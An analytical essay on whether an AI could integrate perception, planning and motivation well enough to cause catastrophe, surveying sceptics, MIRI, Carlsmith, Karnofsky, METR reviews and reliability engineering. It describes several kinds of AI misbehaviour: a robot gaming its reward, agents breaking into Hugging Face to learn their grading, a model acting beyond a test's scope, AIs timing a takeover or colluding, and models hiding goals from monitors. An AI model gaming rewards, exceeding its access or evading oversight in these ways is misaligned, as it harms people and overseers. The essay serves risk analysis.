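# Can strong perception, reasoning and motivation be joined into one AI agent that does not defeat itself?

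## The argument, its four premises and who has made it

The integration argument is a sceptical position on whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe on its own. Its proponents grant that machines may come to see, reason and plan very well. They doubt that anyone will get these abilities to work together in one machine reliably enough, and for long enough, to do damage on a historic scale, because they think such a complicated machine would defeat itself first.

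Suppose engineers build a household robot from three parts and test each part alone. The vision part names objects in photographs and is almost never wrong. The planning part, given an exact description of a room, finds a good sequence of movements for any chore. The scoring part rates pictures of kitchens for tidiness, and its ratings agree with the owners' ratings. When the engineers connect the three, the robot fails in two ways, although every part still passes its own test. First, the vision part outputs "glass" but not whether the glass is full, because the photograph test never required that, so the robot tips a full glass sideways and spills it on the counter. Second, the planner now searches for whatever raises the tidiness score, which depends on the camera picture. The easiest way to get a high score is to point the camera at a bare, clean wall, so the robot does that and stays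 there.

Each of the three parts is a *module* (or subsystem), a part of a system that does one job and that an engineer can describe separately from the rest. *Integration* is the work of joining parts so that each gets what it needs from the others and the whole pursues its goal. Integration failed twice in the robot, once between vision and planning and once between planning and scoring. The scoring part is the robot's *motivation*, which here means whatever in a system ranks outcomes and so determines what its other abilities are used for. The term does not imply feelings. A *goal-directed agent* is a system that chooses actions by their expected effect on some outcome and adjusts when circumstances change.

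*Robustness* means continuing to work in conditions that nobody built or trained the system for, such as a stranger's kitchen or a power cut. A *self-destructive failure* is one that a system brings on itself and that ends or cripples its ability to pursue its goal, as happened to the robot facing the wall. *Large harm* means mass death or a lasting loss of human control. A robot crushing a worker is an accident rather than large harm, and the integration argument is compatible with any number of such accidents.

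### The four premises

1. Large harm needs several strong abilities at once.
2. Strong parts do not by themselves work well together.
3. The whole must stay robust in the open world for as long as the harm takes.
4. Systems that fall short fail early and visibly, before large harm.

Premise 2 is modest because of the words "by themselves". It means only that joining the parts is a separate task, and that good results on each part's own test are weak evidence that joining them will succeed. Premise 3 adds a requirement about time. If a harmful plan takes months, the system has to keep working through all the surprises in that period, including people's efforts to stop it.

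Premise 4 differs from the other three because it concerns the order of events. Someone could accept the first three and still think that a badly joined system might fail late, fail unnoticed, or do damage as it fails, just as a chemical plant can poison a town without having a coherent purpose.

### Three conclusions that need different premises

Sceptics draw conclusions of very different strength from this material. The strongest is that large harm will not happen, but the four premises together do not establish that. Even if joining strong parts takes extra work, somebody may do it. The strongest conclusion needs a fifth premise, that neither human engineers nor the AI systems they assign to the job will ever finish it.

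A more careful sceptic expects that large harm, if it comes, will come late and after warnings. This view needs all four premises. The first three are the reason to expect a delay, since even after the separate abilities reach a dangerous level, it takes further time to make them work together and keep working outside the laboratory. Premise 4 is the reason to expect warnings. That further time could shrink to nothing if whatever improves the abilities improves their joining at the same rate.

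The mildest conclusion is that large harm is less likely than a simple account suggests. In that account, the danger follows directly from each ability being strong on its own. This leaves out a step at which things can go wrong, so premise 1 and either premise 2 or premise 3 are enough to support the conclusion. Premise 4 can be false here, as long as a botched system's failure is not itself a large harm. However, the conclusion doesn't specify how much less likely large harm is. It is true whether the missing step fails one time in a hundred or ninety-nine.

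### Fragments from 2011 and 2012

Parts of the argument appear in email interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted with AI researchers. His questions, collected in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, covered when AI would match people at science and engineering, whether such an AI could quickly rewrite itself into something far superior, and how likely it was to cause human extinction. Kruel questioned 37 experts, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. Among those who gave full numbers, the median respondent put a 50% chance on human-level AI by 2035. Most respondents appear to have found it implausible that such an AI would cause human extinction.

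Their reasons matter more here than their votes. Michael Littman, who works on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), came closest to premise 2. He described human intelligence as many layers of interacting subsystems, most of them hard to get right, and predicted that getting them right would barely improve the whole. The last five years before human-level AI would therefore look dull. This is a problem for anyone who expects warnings, because if the parts add so little until the whole comes together, outsiders will see little until then. Littman put the chance of extinction from badly made AI near zero, but for a different reason. He thought human stupidity was a more likely cause of collapse.

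Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, also thought that human intelligence involved many abilities and would need many technologies. He put the chance of extinction during the century at 0.01%, but gave a 50% chance that a machine at human level would make itself vastly superhuman within days. He evidently did not think the number of abilities would slow a machine that already had them. Pat Hayes, a researcher in knowledge representation, gave a fictional example of self-destructive failure. HAL, the computer in *2001*, failed its mission because it had a nervous breakdown, which Hayes blamed on bad engineering. The computer scientist Peter Bentley rejected the reassurance in premise 4 outright. He thought the danger came from AI so stupid that it killed people by accident, not from clever AI.

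None of these researchers combined the points into one argument. Kruel went further in two posts. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* he argued that the probability of an "intelligence explosion", a rapid run of self-improvement, is the probability that five claims are all true. Self-improvement of that kind must be logically possible, physically possible and affordable; it must be the default result of building general AI; and the development of such AI must go quickly. Kruel then added further requirements, among them that an AI at each level of intelligence can handle its own complexity. That requirement is close to the integration argument. The others concern self-improvement, and an AI could still be capable of large harm even if self-improvement is slow.

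In *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, Kruel used a shopper called Mary to show how listing an event's conditions differently can make it sound more or less likely. A purchase sounds likely if we say Mary will buy something if she is hungry, or thirsty, or needs a coffee machine. It sounds less likely if we say she will buy something only if she has money, and needs something, and the shop is open. One commenter replied that the choice between the two forms was a false one, since any such claim can logically be rewritten in either.

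The commenter was right about the logic, and the probabilities show what is missing. For requirements A₁ to Aₙ,

P(all) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₙ given all the earlier ones).

If five requirements each have a probability of 0.8 and are independent, the chance of meeting all five is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If a single cause makes them all succeed or all fail together, the chance is still 0.8. Knowing the number of requirements is therefore of little use without knowing how they depend on one another. With AI the dependence could be strong, because one training process may improve several abilities together.

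### Brooks's essay and the 2015 reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and was running Rethink Robotics when he wrote *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), an essay on the website Robohub. He gave a specific version of premise 1, arguing that an AI that could succeed at malevolence would need a direct understanding of the world, dexterous hands or other tools that could out-manipulate people, and an understanding of humans deep enough to outwit them.

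His evidence for premise 2 came from his own products. A Roomba finds its way around rearranged furniture, uses triply redundant methods to detect a drop in the floor, and circles over one spot while its acoustic sensor picks up dirt rattling in the airflow. But it has no category for humans or houses, so it can't connect the dirt to the people whose floor it cleans. Baxter, Rethink's factory robot, learns a job from a person and backs off when it bumps into one, but its software doesn't connect the person who trains it with the person in its way. In both robots the parts work but don't share a common picture of the world. As a remedy, Brooks considered connecting such a robot to something like Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* He judged the difficulties enormous and poorly understood, and added that no one was really trying.

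Brooks also gave a timeline, which now looks too pessimistic. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, the next thirty years would bring AI with "the intentionality of a lizard". Twelve years later, AI agents take a goal in plain English, divide it into steps, and change course when a step fails. They sometimes work this way for hours. Philosophers can debate whether that is real intention, but as goal-directed behaviour it is well beyond a lizard's. People are now trying to connect broad knowledge to robots too. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, was an early example of a robot controller that drew on text and images from the web. Brooks also doubted that deep learning would help a machine work out what would follow if something it knew were false, but language models now do this routinely.

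His estimate that malevolent AI was "most likely, centuries" away could still prove right, but it has lost much of its support, except where hands are concerned. In November 2026 Robohub reported that the AI100 report, part of a long-running Stanford University study of the field, lists embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body) as an open grand challenge.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, replied to Brooks in January 2015. Its *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* points out an inconsistency in his claims about when human-level AI will arrive. Brooks had cited a study of 95 predictions, in which experts did no better than anyone else, and had concluded that everyone was guessing. He then told his readers to relax because human-level AI was centuries off. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, objected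 that ignorance should lower confidence both that human-level AI is near and that it is far off.

MIRI's main point was that an AI could cause harm without malice. The scenario it defended, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, rests on two abilities, planning and scientific induction. Planning means coming up with sequences of actions and promoting those that rank higher. Scientific induction means devising and testing models that predict. The AI researcher Stuart Russell explained how the harm could happen. If a system can influence n variables and its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values in search of a slightly better score, and people may care a great deal about one of those. For example, a planner that maximises a factory's output, with no term for the river in its objective, may boil the river.

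This reply removes hostile intent from Brooks's list and treats an understanding of humans as something a good enough scientist could acquire along the way. More than one item still remains. MIRI's model was Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, extended from chessboards to arbitrary arrangements of physical things. MIRI granted that such a system would need more general ways of choosing actions and would have to learn the "rules" of different environments. A supporter of the integration argument would see premise 3 in that concession.

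The sharpest disagreement is over premise 4, which Brooks never defended, presumably because he expected no machine to get far enough for it to matter. Bostrom's argument assumes, in MIRI's words, that a mismatch between intended and actual code "would not necessarily incapacitate the AI". MIRI's example was Knight Capital, a trading firm whose defective software made millions of automated trading decisions over forty-five minutes in 2012 and cost the firm $440 million. The software kept trading efficiently, but it made the wrong trades. A sceptic can also cite Knight Capital, because the software mostly harmed its own operator and the failure was obvious at once.

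### titotal's argument from flaws

In 2023 the forum writer titotal, a computational physicist, filled in much of what Brooks had left out. titotal argues that if something is true of all complex software, and also of all humans and animals, people should expect it of an advanced AI until someone gives a very good reason not to. Having flaws is one such property. Developers mainly remove the flaws that hurt performance on the task they are training for, and the rest survive. Bobby Fischer, for example, believed wild conspiracy theories, but they did not harm his chess. A flaw of that kind can stay hidden until the system attempts something far from its training, such as conquering the planet.

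In titotal's view, self-repair only partly solves the problem, because a flawed system repairs itself with flawed tools. An AI that starts out practically certain that the earth is flat will invent more and more elaborate conspiracies to explain the evidence rather than reason its way to the truth. The mathematics of belief revision supports this in the limiting case, where a probability of exactly 1 never changes, whatever the evidence.

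Advanced AI will very likely have flaws, but it is harder to show that they will be disabling. Fischer's example supports the first claim and weakens the second, since he was badly wrong about the world and still beat nearly everyone at chess. If one or two strong abilities were enough for large harm, flaws elsewhere would not prevent it, so titotal's argument depends on premise 1. It also depends on training staying narrow. Developers who train agents on long and varied work, such as running projects, breaking into computer networks to test them, or negotiating, will remove the flaws that matter for that work, and a plan for large harm would consist largely of similar work. Some researchers make the stronger claim that systems become less coherent as they become smarter, and if that were true, the argument would avoid this objection.

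titotal expects competition among AIs to produce the warnings in premise 4. An AI that wants to take over but waits for a better moment risks losing its chance to a newer AI with different goals. Some will therefore try too early and fail, and people will then watch the remaining systems more closely. This requires several rival AIs, each willing to risk failure. titotal treats the motive to take over and the capacity to do it as separate thresholds, but concedes that they may be linked, because an AI too weak to win may realise this and never try.

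## Which abilities an AI would need to cause large harm

The strength of premise 1, that a dangerous AI would need several strong abilities at once, depends on how the abilities combine. In a *conjunctive* case, the AI must have every ability on a list. In a *disjunctive* case, any one of several routes is enough to reach the same result. Wording can suggest either case, as with Kruel's shopper, so it helps to work with numbers.

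### "And" lists and "or" lists

Suppose a route to large harm requires four abilities, and a future AI has a 0.7 chance of being good enough at each. If the four are independent, the chance that it has all of them is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If there are three such routes, independent of one another and with no ability in common, the chance that the AI has every ability needed for at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 0.24)³, or about 56%. Adding two more routes more than doubles the chance, even though the estimate for each ability stays the same.

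Real routes overlap. If planning is on all three lists, and the other three abilities on each list are different, then

P(at least one route) = 0.7 × [1 − (1 − 0.7³)³] ≈ 0.7 × 0.72 ≈ 0.50.

The 0.7 in front is the chance that the AI can plan well enough, and the total can't rise above it however many routes we add. An ability that every route needs therefore matters far more than one that only a single route needs. A defender of premise 1 should care less about how long any list of abilities is than about which abilities appear on every list.

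Long lists also invite what Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called the multiple-stage fallacy. People who commit it treat the stages leading to an outcome as independent, rarely give any stage a probability close to 1, and forget that the outcome might come about by a path that skips their stages. In August 2015, for example, the election forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave Trump an even chance of surviving each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination the next year. That alone proves little, since things with a 2% chance do happen, but the reasoning was faulty anyway. A candidate who has already got through five stages is stronger than most people thought at the start, so his chance at the sixth is probably well above a half.

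It is just as easy to overestimate the risk by treating routes to large harm as independent. If ten routes each had an independent 20% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 89%. But if all ten need an ability that no AI will have, the real chance is zero.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith avoided the first half of the fallacy by estimating the probability of each of six premises on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The premises are that (1) dangerous AI systems become possible and affordable by 2070, (2) people have strong incentives to build them, (3) safe ones are much harder to build than ones that merely look good enough to use, (4) some of them seek power in very damaging ways, (5) this causes humanity to lose power permanently, and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith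 gave 65% to the first premise and about 5% to all six together. The other five therefore multiply to about 8%, a geometric average of about 60% each.

Because the estimate multiplies six factors, small changes in each can change the total a lot. Raising each factor by an eighth is enough to double it, and by May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the total to more than 10%. The estimate also covers only the risk from AIs with faulty objectives that seek power. Carlsmith mentions other reasons to worry about AI, and their probability would add to the total.

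### From superhuman at everything to human-level in bulk

The most demanding list requires AI to beat people at everything. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's introduction to the subject, predicts that human-level AI will lead quickly to AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. If large harm required that much, premise 1 would easily be true. But although *The Problem* argues that such AI would be lethal, it doesn't argue that less capable AI would be safe. Sceptics who attack this picture often treat superiority in everything as necessary for large harm, when the paper only presents it as sufficient.

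Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six strategic abilities: improving AI itself, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Bostrom thought that an AI with a superhuman ability to improve AI could use it to acquire the other five. Only that ability has to be superhuman at the start, and the others can be adequate or even missing. The AI's strategic planning has to catch up before it meets organised opposition. It can earn or steal money, hardware and physical labour, or persuade people to provide them.

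A supporter of the integration argument should question the shortcut, because it works only if skill at AI research leads to skill at everything else, including abilities that nobody can test quickly. An AI can check in minutes whether a new algorithm runs faster, but not whether its next version would outwit a government.

Kaj Sotala, who had objected to Brooks's use of the forecasting study, argued for "or" lists directly in a 2018 chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. Bostrom had mostly asked what would let an AI dominate the world, but Sotala also asked what would let it cause a catastrophe, meaning ten million deaths or more. For that, an AI might need only one "crucial capability", an ability so far ahead of the defences that the AI could be at or below human level in much else. Examples included cyberwarfare, biological warfare and manipulating people. The AI might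 not even need to escape from its owners, because they might find it profitable to let it act freely.

Carlsmith lists three abilities. First, the AI must outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion, though this set could be small. Second, it must make and carry out plans using a model of the world. Third, that model must cover what would follow from gaining power over people. Only the first ability has to be superhuman. For the third, it is enough that the AI can predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people turning it off. The list leaves out money, hardware and allies because a power-seeking system would set out to get them.

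In Carlsmith's definition, a dangerous system may be made up of many smaller ones, and its goals need not be simple, long-term or constant. But it must use its knowledge in making its own plans, so a language model that only knows a great deal about power doesn't qualify. This requirement is integration in the sense of premise 2. Carlsmith also chose conditions that lean towards necessary rather than sufficient, so an AI could meet all three and still not be much of a threat on its own.

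Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did not assume even one superhuman ability. His 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* is based on the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year. If those copies worked together against people, they could win even if none were cleverer than a capable human. They could recruit human allies and buy or build whatever equipment they needed. Karnofsky's argument therefore doesn't require the abilities in premise 1 to be "strong", but it still requires "several" of them, since each copy has to be competent at most of what people do.

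Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that power may depend more on the combined work of many people than on individual intelligence. She imagines Alice, a genius in the stone age, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average person today, who can order drinks from across the ocean because of the society around him. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat cleverer than one person therefore could not match a hundred thousand people with laboratories. Grace adds that power also depends on money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for being trustworthy, any of which an AI might lack.

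Karnofsky's scenario has enough AI copies to staff thousands of Manhattan Projects, so the point about numbers doesn't refute him. Grace treats the amount of AI labour as an open empirical question. She writes that AIs that together are slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while AIs with the ability of a million human civilisations probably could. Her disagreement with Karnofsky is about whom the labour would serve, which depends on the AIs' motivation and on whether many copies would share the same aim. Grace expects most of the labour to go into tasks that people assign, with the proceeds going to the systems' owners. Karnofsky's scenario needs a large share of the copies to pursue an aim of their own.

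These lists have only a few requirements in common. An AI acting on its own has to plan using a fairly accurate picture of the world and of how people will react, and something has to keep it working towards the same result for as long as the plan takes. Brooks's list includes hands, but none of the others require the AI itself to have them. No superhuman ability appears on all the lists.

The abilities an AI would need also depend on the kind of harm. Mass death might require only that core and one very strong ability, because the damage would remain even if the AI broke down the next day. A lasting loss of human control requires many more abilities, because the AI has to hold what it has taken against people who adapt, and keep its power supply and hardware running without their help.

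### People as substitute parts

A corporation gets its eyes, hands and voice by hiring people, and the resulting goal-directed system can design an airliner, which no single person could do. Hiring is therefore a well-tested way to add missing abilities. An AI that hired people would avoid the problem of building a robot that understands what it is doing, which Brooks found so hard, because a human helper already has vision, dexterity and common sense that work together.

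Grace, by contrast, uses corporations to question the usual argument for AI catastrophe. With a few words changed, that argument would imply that corporations will destroy the world, and they have not. She considers the reply that corporations consist of people, who can rein them in to some extent. An AI that depended on human helpers would face the same restraint. If each of twenty helpers had an independent 5% chance of alerting someone, the chance that at least one did so would be 64%. The restraint is weaker when helpers don't know what they are contributing to, and absent when the AI needs no helpers.

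Computer attacks are the main example of such work. Kapoor and Narayanan are computer scientists who generally expect AI to change society slowly, as earlier technologies did. But in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they single out these attacks as an urgent risk because agents can carry them out autonomously. Their leading example is an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded in an evaluation.

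Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a similar case. The UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Neither incident came close to causing large harm. Kapoor and Narayanan think such agents are still far from causing serious damage and are bad at hiding what they have done.

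People can also give an AI agent some of the access it would need to cause harm. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do and how risky they are, based its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on a pilot study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. An agent used inside an AI company doesn't need to break in, because the company has already given it some of the access that an outsider would have to gain.

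In misuse, a person supplies the motivation, judgement and patience, and uses AI for the one thing they can't do. The journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries about this far more than about AI acting alone. A single strong ability in the AI can be enough here, and the other three premises don't help much either, since a human keeps the effort on course. The integration argument is about AI acting on its own, so its reassurance shouldn't be extended to misuse. In an intermediate case, someone gives an AI a harmful aim and leaves it to run, so the AI gets its motivation from outside but must manage everything else itself.

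### The uneven profile of AI at the end of 2026

If an AI needs every ability on a list to cause large harm, its weakest one limits how dangerous it is, whereas if any one of them is enough, its strongest matters most. The difference matters a great deal for current systems because their abilities are so uneven. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they underplayed this "jaggedness" and therefore underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

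AI is far more capable in mathematics and programming than in physical work. AI systems now prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades. In June, METR (2026) reported results from MirrorCode, a set of tests in which an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Current agents complete some tasks of this kind that would take people weeks. Driverless taxis are a success, but Skorburg (2026) points out in *Will AI Harm Us?* that Waymo spent more than a decade on them and began in restricted areas with easy roads and good weather. Skorburg thinks the gap between what language-model agents can do and how reliably they do it protects people from a sudden AI takeover for now.

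Poor physical skills are not much of an obstacle if people can do the physical work. A weakness in planning or judgement is more serious, because every route to large harm needs them, and there is some evidence of one. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. It also occasionally misread detailed instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to aim for and which information to prioritise. An agent that writes excellent code towards a badly chosen target has a milder form of the problem shown by the household robot facing the wall. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

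Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment (badly wrong aims) is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm. On this account, a model would cause a catastrophe only if it were able to, were inclined to, and got past the safeguards. METR gave its most direct judgement on large harm that October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put much less weight on the safeguards or on the training meant to give the models good aims.

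METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during that process.

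The three parts of Anthropic's case are also less independent than they look. A model that could hide its abilities from testers could probably hide its goals too, and would be more likely to get past the monitoring. Multiplying three small probabilities would then greatly understate the risk. If the risk is low because the model's ability is limited, an increase in ability could weaken all three protections at once.

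METR had reached a similar position in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed that this was very unlikely, because later evidence indicated that the model in question, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't automate research. But it found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. That evidence included a staff survey in which the company had counted one missing answer as a "no".

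By the autumn there was less reason for this kind of reassurance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again rates the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The central finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, is that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. More than half of the speed-up is probably due to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found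 most informative, and much of that evidence was open to more than one reading. Still, it is the first sizeable sign that Bostrom's shortcut, from improving AI to everything else, may work at least in part. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

METR's finding that the models lacked the ability fits premise 1, but it isn't evidence that strong parts fail to work together. A model can be harmless because it lacks a part or because its parts don't work together. The difference matters for forecasting because the next model may have the missing part.

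Premise 1 holds, but in a narrower form than sceptics usually defend. To cause large harm on its own, an AI must be able to plan over the whole length of the task with a sound understanding of the world and the people in it, keep to one aim throughout, and either be far ahead in at least one ability or exist in enormous numbers. It can get most other things it needs from people, unless it intends to keep control permanently. So only a few abilities must be strong, but they direct all the others, and so far they have lagged behind mathematics and coding.

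## How systems of many parts fail and how engineers make them reliable

Premises 2 and 3 of the integration argument are about getting strong parts to work together and keeping them working. Engineers have faced both problems in machines since at least the Second World War. They have developed a theory of when a system of many parts will fail, and official inquiries have traced some of the worst failures step by step.

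### The series rule

German engineers took great care over the parts of the V-1 flying bomb, but the first ten all exploded on the launch pad or came down too soon, in the English Channel, according to Høyland and Rausand (1994) in *A brief history of reliability*. The engineer Robert Lusser explained the problem with a short calculation, though Rausand and Haugen, in *History of Risk Assessment*, give part of the credit to his colleague Erich Pieruschka.

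A *series system* works only if every one of its parts works. Let r₁ be the probability that the first part works for the whole mission, r₂ the probability for the second, and so on. If the parts fail independently, the success of one doesn't change the odds for the next, so the probability that all of them work is

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ.

If a system needs all its parts to work and the parts fail independently, ten parts that each work with probability 0.9 make a system that works with probability 0.35. A hundred parts at 0.99 make one that works with probability 0.37. For a hundred-part system to reach 0.9, each part has to reach about 0.999.

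The same arithmetic applies to time. A machine with a 0.99 chance of getting through any one day has a 0.37 chance of getting through a hundred days if nobody repairs it. Similarly, an AI agent that makes occasional uncorrected mistakes is less likely to succeed the longer its task is.

However, the rule only determines how reliable the parts have to be, and rocket engineers have often made them that reliable. The Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental missile, failed in May and July 1957, flew in August and put Sputnik into orbit in October. The American Thor and Delta rockets succeeded in about 92% of 768 launches. To succeed that often, a rocket with a thousand parts that all had to work would need an average part reliability of about 0.9999.

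### Voting, spares and second tries

*Redundancy* means using spare or repeated parts so that a system still works when some of them fail. In two-out-of-three voting, engineers install three copies of a part and accept the answer that at least two of them give. If each copy works with probability r, independently of the others, all three work with probability r³ and exactly two work with probability 3r²(1 − r), so the trio works with probability 3r² − 2r³. When r is 0.9, this is 0.972. A system that needs all ten of its parts to work has a 0.35 probability of working with single parts and 0.75 with a trio in place of each part, provided that the voting device never fails.

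Voting helps only if each copy works more than half the time. The ten-part system works only 35% of the time, so if engineers build three complete copies, the chance that at least two work is 28%. They would do better to copy each part separately. Udwadia compared the two approaches for several common types of system in *A Note on the Reliability of Redundant Systems* and found that copying components is generally better than copying whole subsystems.

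If engineers can tell which copy is working, they need only one good copy instead of a majority. Similarly, if they can detect a failure and try again, only one attempt has to succeed. The table compares these arrangements for ten parts that each work with probability 0.9, assuming failures are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance that the whole works |
|---|---|
| Three complete systems, at least two must work | 0.28 |
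| One copy of each part | 0.35 |
| Three complete systems, any one is enough | 0.72 |
| Three copies of each part, at least two must work | 0.75 |
| One copy of each part, with a second try after a failure | 0.90 |
| Three copies of each part, any one is enough | 0.99 |

Second tries matter a great deal for an AI agent, because it can often retry a step with little time or effort. But it has to notice that the step failed and still be able to continue, as a programmer can after a program crashes but a conspirator can't after alerting the police.

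### When the spares fail together

The four highest figures in the table are too high if copies, or repeated tries, tend to fail together. In a *common-cause failure*, a single cause disables several parts at once and so defeats the redundancy. Suppose each part still fails 10% of the time, including 2% of the time when a shared cause, such as a design error, disables every copy of it. Two-out-of-three voting then raises each part's reliability to about 0.96 rather than 0.972, and the ten-part system's to 0.68 rather than 0.75. Adding more copies can't raise any part above 0.98, so the whole system can't do better than 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82.

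A series system works only if every part works, so it is more reliable when its parts tend to succeed together. An AI's abilities may be linked in this way if one training process produces them all, but that process could also make copies of the AI poor backups for one another. If a thousand copies vote on an answer, the vote will remove random slips but not a misunderstanding they all share. Karnofsky's scenario, in which hundreds of millions of copies work together, has the same weakness.

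### Von Neumann's unreliable components

The voting calculation assumed a perfect voting device. In 1952 the mathematician John von Neumann considered machines in which every component can make mistakes, including the ones that correct other components' mistakes. In his lectures, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, he proved that such a machine can keep its errors under control as long as its components are not too unreliable.

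His simplest case uses a component that takes three inputs and outputs whatever the majority of them are. Suppose each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the component itself malfunctions with probability ε. At least two inputs are wrong with probability Θ = 3η² − 2η³, so the output is wrong with probability

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)Θ.

If a majority component malfunctions with probability ε = 1% and each of its three inputs is wrong 10% of the time, its output is wrong 3.7% of the time. Feeding three such outputs into another majority component reduces the error to 1.4%, and further rounds bring it down to just over 1%. The error can't fall below ε, because the last component can always malfunction. If ε is one sixth or more, each round brings the output closer to being wrong half the time. One sixth is therefore an error threshold, below which correction removes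 errors faster than it adds them.

An arbitrary circuit is harder to protect because a component's inputs don't always have to agree. Von Neumann's proof for the general case requires ε to be below 0.73%, and it roughly triples the number of components for every step in the longest chain of operations. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ components, which he noted was more than the estimated number of electrons in the universe.

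A second method needs far fewer components. It sends each signal along a bundle of lines and counts it as "yes" if at least 93% of the lines are active and "no" if at most 7% are. After every operation, another stage pushes the lines back towards agreement. This works if components malfunction less than 1.07% of the time. For a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that each malfunctioned in 0.5% of operations, von Neumann calculated that about 14,000 lines per bundle would allow eight hours between errors. Adding 25% more lines would make the computer roughly 1,600 times as reliable. He judged this impractical with the technology of his day, but not necessarily unreasonable for components as small as those in a brain.

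*Reliable Computation in Computing Systems Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) extended the result by showing that a computer made entirely of unreliable components can work reliably on stored information. Gács (1986) pointed out that such a computer needs massive parallelism and must constantly maintain its stored information, which decays wherever the machine keeps it.

So no general law makes a complex machine less reliable than its parts. But von Neumann's result assumes that every component has the same fixed chance of error, whatever its inputs and history, and he called this assumption unrealistic. He also warned that a circuit with feedback can store an error and keep repeating it, which would destroy the independence that the voting needs. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings,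 because they required better neurons than he could expect in real brains. The method also doesn't correct design errors, so a machine designed to compute the wrong thing will do so very reliably.

### Building in stages and fixing the weakest part

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1962) considered how anyone manages to assemble a complicated thing at all. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who both make watches of 1,000 parts and have to keep answering the phone. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora first makes stable sub-assemblies of about ten parts, then joins ten of those into a larger one, and then joins ten of the larger ones into a watch.

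Suppose there is a 1% chance that the phone rings each time either man adds a piece. Tempus finishes one watch in about 23,000 attempts and fits an average of 2.3 million pieces per finished watch. Hora has to complete 111 sub-assemblies per watch, but when the phone rings he loses only the one he is working on. He fits an average of about 1,170 pieces per finished watch, roughly a two-thousandth as many as Tempus.

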